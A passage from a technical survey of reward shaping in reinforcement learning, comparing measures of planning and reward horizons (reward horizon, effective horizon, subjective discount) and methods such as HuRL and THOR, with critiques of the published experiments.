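Now the agent starts at the closed end of a narrow passage. The goal is two steps away in a straight line, but a wall blocks the way. The only route leads five steps back up the passage, two across and five down to the goal, 12 in total. Walking into a wall leaves the agent in place and still gives a reward of −1.

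Without a potential, the agent has to plan 13 steps ahead. Over 12 steps, taking the route and walking into the wall 12 times both cost 12, so the agent has no reason to prefer the route. Over 13 steps, the route still costs 12, but every plan that starts by wasting a step costs 13.

If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, staying put for H steps scores −H − 2. This score is hard to beat because the first half of the route leads away from the goal. The agent gets closer than 2 to the goal only on the 11th step, when it is on the other side of the wall, one step from the goal.

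With one-step lookahead, the agent prefers the wall. With two to ten steps, plans that begin by leaving at best tie with plans that begin by walking into the wall, because leaving the dead end and coming back scores the same as staying. With 11 steps, the route scores −11 − 1 = −12, while the best plan that starts by wasting a step scores −13.

The potential cuts the lookahead horizon only from 13 to 11. In a dead end like this one, the reduction equals the straight-line distance. If the way round took 100 steps instead of 12, and the last part was again a straight run, the horizon would fall from 101 to 99.

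Eleven steps are enough because they take the agent past the misleading region to a state where the potential is exact. This does not follow from the error formula, because the potential at the dead end is wrong by 10 and, without discounting, increasing H does not shrink the effect of errors.

Something similar happens in a simulation from *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, in which a humanoid robot lying on its back has to stand up and its reward depends on its height. With a short planning horizon and no end score, the robot quickly sits up but does not find the sequence of movements that leads to standing. It consistently stands when the end score is a value function learned from its experience.

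The learned values were not accurate enough for the robot to choose actions greedily by looking one step ahead, and doing so gave poor results. But when the robot planned 64 steps, or about half a second, it could rise from the floor even with all rewards during the plan removed and only the learned value at the end kept.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained policies on shaped rewards over a limited number of steps, with potentials estimated from demonstrations. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must get up a hill, one step was enough for good average performance. In simulated robots with larger state spaces, one-step training achieved very little, and good results required training over about 20% to 30% of the task's full length. They attributed this to less accurate potentials, since the demonstrations covered only a small part of those state spaces.

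### When longer plans stop helping

The bounds imply that a longer plan can only improve the guarantee, but they assume that the agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly and always finds the best plan. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) drops both assumptions and accounts for errors in the model and the search as well as the value function. A longer plan depends less on the potential but more on the model's predictions.

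The truck study by Hamze and colleagues compares these effects on a simulated three-lane highway. The planner chooses speeds and lane changes for a heavy truck in steps of 0.4 seconds. Other vehicles react to the truck, but the planner assumes that they keep their current acceleration and that they stay in their lane unless they are already changing lanes. The end score is a value function that the experimenters trained beforehand with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Each setting ran for 100 episodes.

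| Steps planned | Collisions without end score | Collisions with it | Average cost without | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0% | 234,519 | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1,769 | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 830 | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 1,259 | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 754 | 1,872 |

When planning one step ahead, the agent crashed in most episodes without the end score and never crashed with it. Planning two steps ahead without the end score also prevented every crash. Planning three steps with the end score had a lower average cost than planning five without it, but this comparison is less certain because costs varied greatly between episodes (the standard deviations were 1,488 and 2,019).

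With the end score, planning four or five steps gave higher average costs than planning three. One likely reason is that predictions of other vehicles' positions get worse with every step. The best horizon also depended on measurement noise. Without it, planning two steps with the end score gave an average cost of 257, compared with 1,015 for three steps.

The shorter plans did not save time either. The planner had to run the network for every state where a plan could end, so planning three steps with the end score took 92 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for planning five steps without it.

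## Do measures of horizon predict which rewards are learned faster?

The lookahead horizon describes an agent that plans with a model, but most agents learn from experience. Researchers have proposed three measures to predict learning speed from a task's rewards. If one worked well, a designer could use it to compare potentials before training an agent.

### The reward horizon

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) measures the delay between a decision and reliable feedback on it. The paper covers tasks with a fixed starting state and a limit on episode length. The critical region is the set of states that an agent can reach from the start by acting optimally. An agent that knows what to do in all of these states can ignore the rest.

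Now cut the task down to H steps from some state in the critical region and ignore all later rewards. The full task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold for all such short tasks:

1. Solving the short task gives the right first action for the full task, apart from a small chance of error.
2. Noise does not hide the best policy. For each competing policy, take the noise in the two returns (the square root of their summed variances) and divide it by the difference between the average returns. This ratio must stay below some bound.

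The first condition applies the definition of the lookahead horizon to the critical region. In the original corridor, an agent that starts at distance 5 has a reward horizon of 5, and using V* as the potential reduces it to 1. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the second condition makes no difference there.

Noise does matter in the earlier gamble. With V* as the potential, one step is enough to rank playing safe above gambling, but the noise is 4.9 times the difference between their average rewards. By Laud and DeJong's formula, the agent has to try each action about 65 times to have a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

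A year later, Laud's *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004) replaced the second condition with a tolerance for small mistakes. In the revised definition, the reward horizon is H if any action that is nearly best over H steps is also nearly best in the full task. Two actions of almost equal value then cause no trouble, since either is good enough. Laud also proved that shaping with V* reduces the reward horizon of any task to 1.

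### An algorithm that uses the reward horizon

Laud and DeJong designed a learning algorithm, HORIZON_LEARN, that receives H as an input:

- The agent begins with a random policy and treats every state as unknown.
- In an unknown state, it tries out one of the possible H-step policies.
- When it has tried all of them often enough, it picks the one with the highest average return. It adopts that policy's first action for this state and marks the state as known.
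- In a known state, it takes the action it has adopted. This carries it along the optimal route to states it doesn't know yet.
- It stops after a long enough run of episodes that visit only known states.

The number of episodes this takes grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. The number of states in the whole task does not appear in the bound at all. (In a random environment even an optimal agent can end up almost anywhere, so the theorem counts only the states that it is reasonably likely to visit. The bound also grows if one of these states is hard to reach during learning.)

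The exponential growth comes from trying every H-step policy. In environments with random outcomes, Laud and DeJong's formula undercounts these policies because a policy can respond differently to each outcome. With two actions, two possible outcomes per action and three steps, the formula gives 32 policies instead of 128.

An algorithm can also avoid much of this work by sharing experience between policies. Laud points out that an agent on an open grid can reach only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells within H moves. Five moves allow 1,024 sequences of actions but reach at most 61 cells.

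### Tests with Q-learning

HORIZON_LEARN benefits from a short reward horizon because it takes the horizon as an input and uses it to plan its experiments. Q-learning has no such input, so Laud and DeJong tested whether a short horizon helps it too.

Their task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in a fixed time, which allowed about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping function that had worked well in their earlier research and delayed its rewards. In one version, the robot received nothing for four actions and then, on the fifth, the average shaping reward for all five. The table shows how long the robot took to reach an average distance of 11 metres, over ten runs of each version.

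| When the robot received shaping rewards | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5th action | 2,700 |
| After every 15th action | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The order is as predicted, although the increase is far from exponential. But besides changing the delay, the experiment cut the total shaping reward to a fifth, because the robot received the average of the five rewards instead of their sum. Laud and DeJong also did not measure the reward horizon. They assumed that it equalled the delay, since the shaping function was so successful.

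They also did not show that the shaping function was potential-based. For the walking task, Laud's thesis uses a "progress estimator", which rates every transition, and warns that such functions may change which policy is optimal.

In the thesis, Laud also tested true potentials. An agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid from corner to corner, with the same unreliable moves and step penalties as in Ng and colleagues' grid experiment. Laud divided the grid into diagonal bands, each H steps wide. Cells on the first diagonal of a band had their true V* as potential, and the band's other cells all had its lowest V*. The agent therefore got useful feedback only when it crossed into a new band.

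Across 100 runs of each version, Q-learning slowed down with every increase in H from 1 to 10. It generally kept slowing down as H rose further, and at the maximum of 198 it was almost as slow as without shaping. Above an H of about 100, the slowdown levelled off and some of the learning curves crossed. Laud attributes this to the larger reward for crossing a very wide band, which partly makes up for the longer wait. If so, the delay alone doesn't determine the speed of learning.

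In a separate experiment on the same grid, Laud used V* as the potential. After two million actions, the agent's policies were within a few hundred steps of the optimal route. Without shaping, the agent needed about 19 million actions to find any policy that reached the goal in under 5,000 steps.

These results support the reward horizon as a rough guide to which rewards Q-learning learns faster. But the wider bands also made the potential less accurate, so the grid test can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of error.

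### The effective horizon

The reward horizon leaves out everything that happens after H steps. Yet an agent can learn something about distant rewards without planning that far, by acting randomly and observing the rewards it gets. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built a measure on this idea in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*.

It rests on an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which is for deterministic tasks with A actions and T steps per episode. GORP settles one step of the episode at a time:

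1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the current state.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that carry it out and then continue with random actions to the end.
3. Average the returns from this state onward, and keep the first action of the best sequence.
4. Repeat for the next step of the episode.

In total this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, which equals T² × Aᴴ if

H = k + log_A(m)

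The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It measures both lookahead and noise in steps. With three actions, needing 81 episodes per action sequence adds four steps, because 81 = 3⁴.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. It has 67 tasks from Atari video games, 55 levels from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. For each task they computed a complete table of states, transitions and rewards. The number of states per task ranges from tens to tens of millions.

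In about two-thirds of these tasks, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action with the highest value *under the random policy*, so k = 1 is enough. Practical algorithms also tend to solve these tasks more often than the others. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts a neural-network policy directly. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks where k = 1 is enough, and in 15 of the other 51.

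The effective horizon also predicted how long learning took. Across the tasks that the algorithms solved, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning times and 0.74 with deep Q-learning's, similar to the correlation between the two algorithms' learning times (0.77). The correlations for the lookahead horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the effective planning window, were 0.69 with PPO and 0.58 with deep Q-learning.

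The measure can greatly overestimate learning time when an agent can reuse what it has learned. In a 30-step version of Pong, it predicts that learning takes about 5 billion steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to hit the ball and reused that skill in every round, whereas GORP has to learn each step separately.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extend the measure to random environments in a follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They replace the number of episodes m with a term that depends on the action gap. They take the random policy's action values, apply k − 1 sweeps of value iteration, and find the smallest gap Δ between the values of the best and second-best actions in any state. The measure is then k + log_A(1/Δ²), with k chosen to make it smallest.

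They also replaced GORP with SQIRL, an algorithm that estimates the random policy's values with a neural network. They tested it on versions of the BRIDGE tasks made random by a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and deep Q-learning solved, and none of those that both failed.

### Does the effective horizon predict what shaping does?

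Predicting how shaping changes the difficulty of a single task is a different problem from predicting which of two tasks is harder. To study it, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. They used three potentials, alone or combined: minus the distance to the nearest goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent has picked up at least once.

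They then compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change. The table gives the correlation between the two and the factor by which the typical prediction was wrong. The last row is for measures that do not depend on the rewards and therefore predict no change.

| Prediction from | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | Deep Q-learning: correlation | Deep Q-learning: typical error |
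|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 times | 0.35 | 12 times |
| Lookahead horizon | 0.20 | 2.1 times | 0.70 | 12 times |
| No change | 0 | 1.3 times | 0 | 1.9 times |

The effective horizon gave some indication of which shaped versions would help PPO more, but for deep Q-learning the simpler lookahead horizon correlated twice as strongly with the effect of shaping. Both measures predicted the size of the effect poorly. Shaping typically changed PPO's learning time by a factor of only 1.3, so a designer who expected no effect would usually have been closer than one who relied on either measure. These results support a weaker claim than Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping.

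The comparison also leaves out every task that an algorithm failed to solve with shaping, without it, or both. It therefore can't show whether the measures predict the most important cases, in which shaping makes a task solvable or prevents the agent from solving it.

### Why the effective horizon changed at all

Potential-based shaping should not affect the effective horizon. GORP evaluates an action by the returns from the current state to the end of the episode. If the final potential is zero, shaping shifts all these returns by the same amount, so GORP selects the same actions given the same episodes. The effective horizon for random environments doesn't change either, because shaping leaves the gaps unchanged.

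Sampling noise therefore can't explain why the measure changed in the MiniGrid tests. The most likely explanation is that the final potential was not zero. Laidlaw and colleagues describe adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, but don't mention setting the potential to zero when an episode ends or runs out of time.

For example, suppose an agent on a line has exactly 20 steps to reach a goal 20 steps away, which gives a reward of 1. If it steps toward the goal and then acts randomly, it has a 1 in 524,288 chance of getting there. GORP needs roughly 260,000 episodes per action to find the way, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 19. Shaping with minus the distance as the potential, and a final potential of zero, changes neither the number of episodes nor the effective horizon.

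But if the final potential stays in the return, the return also depends on how close to the goal the agent ends up. Episodes that begin with a step toward the goal end two steps closer on average than those that begin with a step away. Fewer than 20 episodes per action are then enough, and the effective horizon falls to about 5.

Such rewards no longer guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the potential is the number of open doors, for example, the agent earns a lasting bonus for opening a door it doesn't need. The shaping rewards also had no discount, while PPO and deep Q-learning used γ = 0.99 on these tasks. This mismatch amounts to potential-based shaping plus an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(next state) at every step.

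The way Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon may also have contributed. They used upper bounds on it, one of which applies only if every return is either zero or a single nonzero value, as in many tasks with one goal. If a constant is added to all the returns, this bound no longer applies, so the calculated figure can change even though the effective horizon does not.

The effective horizon therefore always predicts that shaping has no effect when the potential follows the rules, even if the potential is V*. This is correct for GORP but may not be correct for PPO or deep Q-learning, because both rely partly on their own estimates of later rewards and do not always wait for complete returns.

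### The subjective discount

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measure the horizon through the discount factor. Suppose a designer has chosen rewards that make a target policy optimal. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor from which the target policy remains optimal at every value up to the real γ. If it is low, the target policy is optimal even for a short-sighted agent.

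Sowerby and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with a goal, a lava pit and slippery moves. Of about ten million random reward functions, 5,000 made the target policy optimal. They ran Q-learning on each of these 5,000 and counted how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. Rewards with a low subjective discount generally produced more correct choices, though the relationship was loose.

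Sowerby and colleagues then searched for the best rewards directly. For a fixed target policy, the value of each action is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the agent visits each kind of state. Finding good rewards is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The program keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 and makes the smallest action gap as large as possible, both at the real discount factor and at a lower one chosen by the designer. They required a gap of at least 0.01.

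On the grid, this reduced the subjective discount to almost zero, from about 0.55, the lowest that random search had found. With the new rewards, Q-learning preferred the correct action in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the grid's usual rewards. However, the agent learned fastest with rewards designed for an intermediate subjective discount, rather than the lowest.

A second set of experiments used a 60-state chain with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. The table also gives the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), for each subjective discount. This is roughly the number of steps over which an agent with that discount factor counts rewards.

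| Rewards on the chain | Subjective discount | Discount horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | None (gap below 0.01) | – |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.925 | 13 steps |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.924 | 13 steps |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.951 | 20 steps |
| The same, but with rewards at every third state that rise toward the goal | 0.823 | 6 steps |
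| A separately chosen reward for every state | 0.213 | 1 step |

The results mostly followed the measure. The agent learned more slowly from the goal reward alone than from the two versions with step penalties. Adding subgoals with a constant reward of −0.7 at every third state slowed learning, while the rising rewards made it much faster than the constant ones. Among the versions that rewarded every state, one with an action gap close to zero did much worse than the one from the linear program.

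Potential-based shaping can also lower the subjective discount. In the five-state corridor, with the same minimum gap of 0.01, the subjective discount is about 0.35 for the original reward and 0 with V* as the potential. Shaping doesn't change the gap at the real discount factor, so that gap can't explain any benefit from a potential.

The comparison between goal rewards and step penalties is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two differ only by a potential and a scale factor. If we add a potential of 1 everywhere except at the goal to the goal reward, each ordinary step gives 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 and the step into the goal gives 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying these rewards by 20 gives exactly the step penalty of −1. The penalty's larger action gap (0.0485, compared with 0.0024) comes entirely from that multiplication.

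With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the gap would be 0.0024 again and there would be no subjective discount, just as for the goal reward. Yet a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero would behave the same as with a penalty of 1, because all its estimates would shrink by the same factor of 20. The penalty's advantage must therefore have another cause. Sowerby and colleagues themselves cite a 1993 explanation by Koenig and Simmons. When estimates start at zero, each penalty makes the action the agent just tried look worse than those it hasn't tried, which leads it to explore.

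## Must the agent be told to look less far ahead?

With a good potential, an agent can choose well by looking only a short way ahead, but most learning algorithms still estimate all the reward that will follow an action, discounted by the task's own γ. Cheng and colleagues argue that shaping alone therefore need not speed up learning, because the algorithm still explores to work out an action's long-term consequences even if the potential already accounts for them. Algorithms that learn from complete returns have even less to gain, as *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) points out, because the potentials cancel over the whole trajectory.

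In the corridor with V* as the potential, a step toward the goal from distance 3 gives a shaped reward of 0, and a step away gives −0.154. The correct shaped values are all zero, but the agent has to learn this. Suppose it has made a few mistakes at distance 2 and estimates that state's value at −0.2, while its estimate for distance 4 is 0. It then values a step toward the goal at 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 and a step away at −0.154, so it steps away. With a discount factor of 0.45, it would value the step toward the goal at −0.09 and choose correctly.

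The remedy is to lower the agent's discount factor as well as shaping the reward. Sun and colleagues credit this idea to Ng's 2003 doctoral thesis, which suggests that lowering the discount factor does little harm once the potential is close to V*. Lowering it is not always necessary. In Laud's grid experiment, using V* as the potential helped Q-learning a great deal with the discount factor unchanged.

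### How HuRL works

Cheng and colleagues call their method heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, or HuRL. The designer supplies a heuristic h, which is a guess at V* and takes the place of the potential, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the original task and records every transition.
2. HuRL replaces each recorded reward r with r + (1 − λ)γh(next state).
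3. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy using these rewards and the discount factor λγ.
4. λ moves closer to 1.

The lower discount factor reduces the weight on later rewards, and the added term gives that weight to h. The agent faces the original task when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it only has to look one step ahead and find the action with the highest r + γh(next state).

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the agent's discount factor is 0.9405, and its discount horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. The lower discount factor also makes returns less noisy. If every reward in a never-ending task carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 2.9 instead of 7.1. An agent that averages returns needs about a sixth as many for the same accuracy.

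In the corridor with h = V* and λ = 0.5, a step toward the goal from distance 3 gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and a step away gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.328. Adding the value of the next state, discounted by 0.45, gives 0.81 and 0.656, which are the original action values.

HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. If we shape HuRL's rewards once more, with h as the potential and λγ as the discount factor, the terms in h(s′) combine:

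r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) + λγh(s′) − h(s) = r + γh(s′) − h(s)

The right-hand side is the ordinary shaped reward for the original γ. HuRL therefore ranks policies exactly as ordinary shaping would if the agent discounted by λγ instead of γ, but the two methods differ in the size of their values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values in the original task lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Cheng and colleagues prove that HuRL's values stay in this range if h does, whereas values under ordinary shaping can fall outside it.

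A lower discount factor works poorly with algorithms that maximize only the return from the starting state. When λ = 0, that return is just the first reward, so the agent would learn nothing about what to do afterwards. HuRL needs an algorithm that learns good choices in every state it visits, as Q-learning does.

### What an imperfect heuristic costs

Ordinary shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even when the potential is poor. HuRL gives up this guarantee while λ is below 1. The method in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps it. The agent computes approximate values from a small set of subgoals and uses them as a potential, because putting them directly into its updates can cause significant bias.

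Cheng and colleagues split the amount by which a policy falls short of V* into two parts, regret and bias. Regret measures how far the policy is from the best one for the changed task, and it is zero once the agent has solved that task. Bias is the price of solving the changed task instead of the original. With Ṽ for the optimal value function of the changed task,

bias = [V*(start) − Ṽ(start)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × the average of [h(s′) − Ṽ(s′)]

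where the average is over the next states s′ that the policy reaches, with earlier ones counting for more.

If h equals V*, the changed task mixes V* with itself, so Ṽ also equals V*. Both brackets are then zero and there is no bias at any λ, so the agent can use the shortest horizon.

If h is within ε of V* everywhere, Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias is at most (1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is loose. At λ = 1 the changed task is the original task and the bias must be zero, but the bound still gives ε. An earlier line of their proof simplifies to a better one:

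bias ≤ 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ)

It is zero at λ = 1 and equals the standard bound for one-step choice at λ = 0. The table compares the two for γ = 0.99.

| λ | Discount horizon | Published bound on the bias | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | ε | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 4.0ε | 2.0ε |
| 0.95 | 17 steps | 35ε | 9.9ε |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 119ε | 19.8ε |
| 0 | 1 step | 10,000ε | 198ε |

The first small reduction in λ shortens the horizon the most for the bias it adds. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 halves the horizon and adds a bias of at most 2ε.

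For a single choice, HuRL has much the same effect as planning a fixed number of steps ahead. The action values of the changed task differ from Q* by at most (1 − λ)γε/(1 − λγ), which is 0.83ε when λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. Planning 17 steps ahead and then applying the same heuristic gives an error of at most 0.99¹⁷ε, or 0.84ε.

### Improvable heuristics

The bias can be much smaller for heuristics that Cheng and colleagues call improvable. A heuristic is improvable if every state has an action for which

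E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

A heuristic h is improvable if the best one-step plan always scores at least as much as h. The value function of any policy is improvable, because it averages over the policy's actions and the best action is at least as good as the average. A heuristic of zero is improvable if no reward is negative.

If h is improvable, the optimal value Ṽ is at least h in every state, for any λ. An agent in the changed task can always take an action that satisfies the condition. If it did this once, then stopped and collected h(s′) in place of all later rewards, it would score r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) + λγh(s′) = r + γh(s′), which on average is at least h(s). If it took another such step before stopping, that step would be worth on average at least the h(s′) it replaces, so the average total wouldn't fall. With more and more steps, the average total approaches the agent's expected return,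 which is therefore at least h(s).

The second bracket in the bias is then never positive. What remains is the shortfall at the start, which is at most (1 − λ)γε/(1 − λγ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the limit on the bias drops from 9.9ε to 0.83ε, and at λ = 0 it drops from 198ε to 0.99ε. The ε in this bound only has to cover the states that an optimal policy visits, so large errors elsewhere do no harm as long as h stays improvable. (An improvable heuristic never exceeds V*, which bears on whether a potential should err high or low.)

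### A better policy can make a worse heuristic

Cheng and colleagues' ten-state chain, with simplified rewards, shows why a random policy's values can guide an agent better than those of a policy with a higher return. The agent starts in state 3, and episodes end in states 1 and 10. The reward is 1 for entering state 1, 10 for entering state 10 and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The best policy from state 3 is to walk right, which returns 5.31.

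A short-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.45 goes left from states 2, 3 and 4, and right from state 5 onward. The table compares the value of its policy with that of a policy that moves at random, both at the original γ.

| State | V* | Short-sighted policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.78 | 1 | 0.857 |
| 3 (start) | 5.31 | 0.9 | 0.793 |
| 4 | 5.90 | 0.81 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 1.219 |

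From the start state, the short-sighted policy earns more than the random one. But when its values are used as the heuristic for a one-step choice, going left scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes left and collects the small reward. With the random policy's values, left scores 0.771 and right scores 0.815, so the agent goes right. The values keep rising along the way, and it collects the large reward.

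The random policy's values are far too low, but they rise toward the far end because random walks sometimes reach it. The short-sighted policy's values are exact from state 5 onward, but the agent would have to look two steps ahead to see them. Both heuristics are improvable, and improvability limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a good choice.

In this version, the short-sighted heuristic works once λ exceeds about 0.04, but in Cheng and colleagues' own chain it still fails at λ = 0.5.

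Later papers have applied the same framework to judgments from AI models. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) uses it to analyse the harm done when vision-language models reward an agent for something it hasn't achieved. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proposes using a language model's feedback as the heuristic, and states that an optimal policy for the changed task is also optimal for the original. That is true if h equals V* or λ equals 1, but it can be false otherwise, as the chain shows.

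### Tests on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target and receives −1 for every step until it gets there. The heuristic for this task was essentially −100 times the distance to the target.

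The other four tasks give frequent rewards, and their heuristics came from data. The experimenters recorded about 500,000 steps using 50 policies of varying quality saved from an earlier SAC run, then fitted a neural network to the returns. All the agents compared below, except those described as plain SAC, began by imitating the actions in this data.

The experimenters tuned SAC for each task first, including its discount factor, and then tuned HuRL's schedule for λ. They ran each method with 30 random seeds. These are the settings they chose:

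| Task | γ | Starting λ | Discount horizon without HuRL | With HuRL, at first | Does λ rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (sparse reward) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | No |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | No |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | Yes |

In three of the five tasks, the best schedule never raised λ noticeably, so the agent kept a short horizon throughout.

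HuRL learned faster in every task, though the gain in HalfCheetah was small and its final policy in Swimmer may have been worse. In Reacher, SAC struggled to learn with either the original reward or potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much sooner. Across the experiments, SAC performed worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a heuristic of zero, which lowers the discount factor without adding anything to the reward. It did not improve on SAC initialized by imitation. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because in Hopper and Humanoid the tuned schedule kept λ close to 1 throughout, so the agent hardly shortened its horizon.

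In Hopper, they then compared several constant values of λ. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, and they concluded that the faster learning came from the shorter horizon combined with the heuristic's guidance. The test can't separate these two causes, because raising λ both lengthens the horizon and shrinks the heuristic's share of the reward.

### Why did ordinary shaping do worse?

Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Ordinary shaping changes the scale of the rewards and values, and algorithms like SAC are very sensitive to scale. HuRL also gives SAC extra information, because the lower discount factor in effect signals that the heuristic is reliable.

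Another group of runs, using ordinary shaping rewards with the discount factor lowered to λγ, could have separated the effect of the horizon from the effects of scale and starting estimates. These runs would rank policies exactly as HuRL does, so any difference from HuRL would come from scale and starting estimates. Any difference from ordinary shaping at the full discount factor would come from the horizon. The tuning also favoured HuRL, which had its own settings to adjust, while ordinary shaping used the learning rates that suited SAC on the original reward.

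The Reacher task is some evidence against the explanation based on scale. HuRL keeps values in their original range only if the heuristic h lies within that range. In Reacher, the penalty is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no state can have a value below −10, but h is already −21 at 0.2 units from the target. HuRL therefore changed the scale in this task too, and it still did well.

The comparisons with plain SAC also don't count the training behind the heuristic, whose data came from policies that SAC had already trained on the same task. Cheng and colleagues similarly left out the earlier training when they tested HuRL on the 16 Procgen games. They ran PPO for 8 million steps per game to obtain the heuristic, then compared PPO with and without HuRL over another 8 million. HuRL helped in half of the games and made little difference in most of the others. It used the same setting in all 16, with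 λ starting at 0.99.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) report less favourable results in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. They trained PPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with five seeds each. Ordinary shaping did no better than the task reward alone. HuRL did better than both, but no better than training only on the hand-designed rewards that came with the tasks.

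They then used 12 reward functions that graduate students had written for a cabinet-opening task. Ordinary shaping and HuRL both had a typical score of 0.00, compared with 0.44 for training on the students' rewards alone. But neither experiment fairly tests HuRL's central idea, because the heuristic was a reward for the current step rather than an estimate of all future reward, and the HuRL objective that Lee and colleagues describe keeps the original discount factor.

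### Cutting the horizon to a fixed number of steps

Truncated Horizon Policy Search (THOR), by Sun and colleagues, shapes rewards with potentials from an expert's demonstrations. It credits each shaped reward only to the last k actions before it, instead of to every earlier action in the episode. With k = 1, THOR becomes an existing imitation method that improves on the expert by at most one step. With no limit on k, it is ordinary reinforcement learning on shaped rewards.

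Sun and colleagues trained a policy to serve as the expert, recorded its behaviour and fitted a value function to the recordings. The learner started from scratch. They ran 25 seeds per setting and tuned only k. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, they cut episodes to 200 steps so that random actions would rarely succeed. THOR learned faster than the unshaped baseline at every k they tried, and by a wide margin with k at 50 or 100. Its results also varied less between runs.

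They also tried shaping over the full horizon in the tasks with continuous actions, and it still beat the unshaped baseline. This contradicts the pattern in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different learning algorithms, tasks and sources of data, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. But the result shows that a neural-network agent can benefit from a potential without a change to its horizon.

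In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) apply the same combination to real robots. They train a policy and its value function in a simulator, where data is easy to collect. On the robot, they use that value function as the potential and optimize only the next H steps. The simulator models details such as a hammer's impact inaccurately, but the value function learned there often still ranks states in the right order. The robot then needs real data only to learn how to reach the better-ranked states.

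The method solved five tasks (hammering, insertion and three kinds of pushing) with up to ten times less real-world data than other fine-tuning methods. Those methods typically keep the full horizon and use the simulator only for a starting point, so the comparison supports combining shaping with a short horizon but doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### Lowering the discount factor elsewhere

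*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) uses the combination missing from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. It starts from a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that some action can always reduce until the robot is stable. A controller that reduces this measure at every step is certain to stabilize the robot, so the long-term goal becomes a condition on each step.

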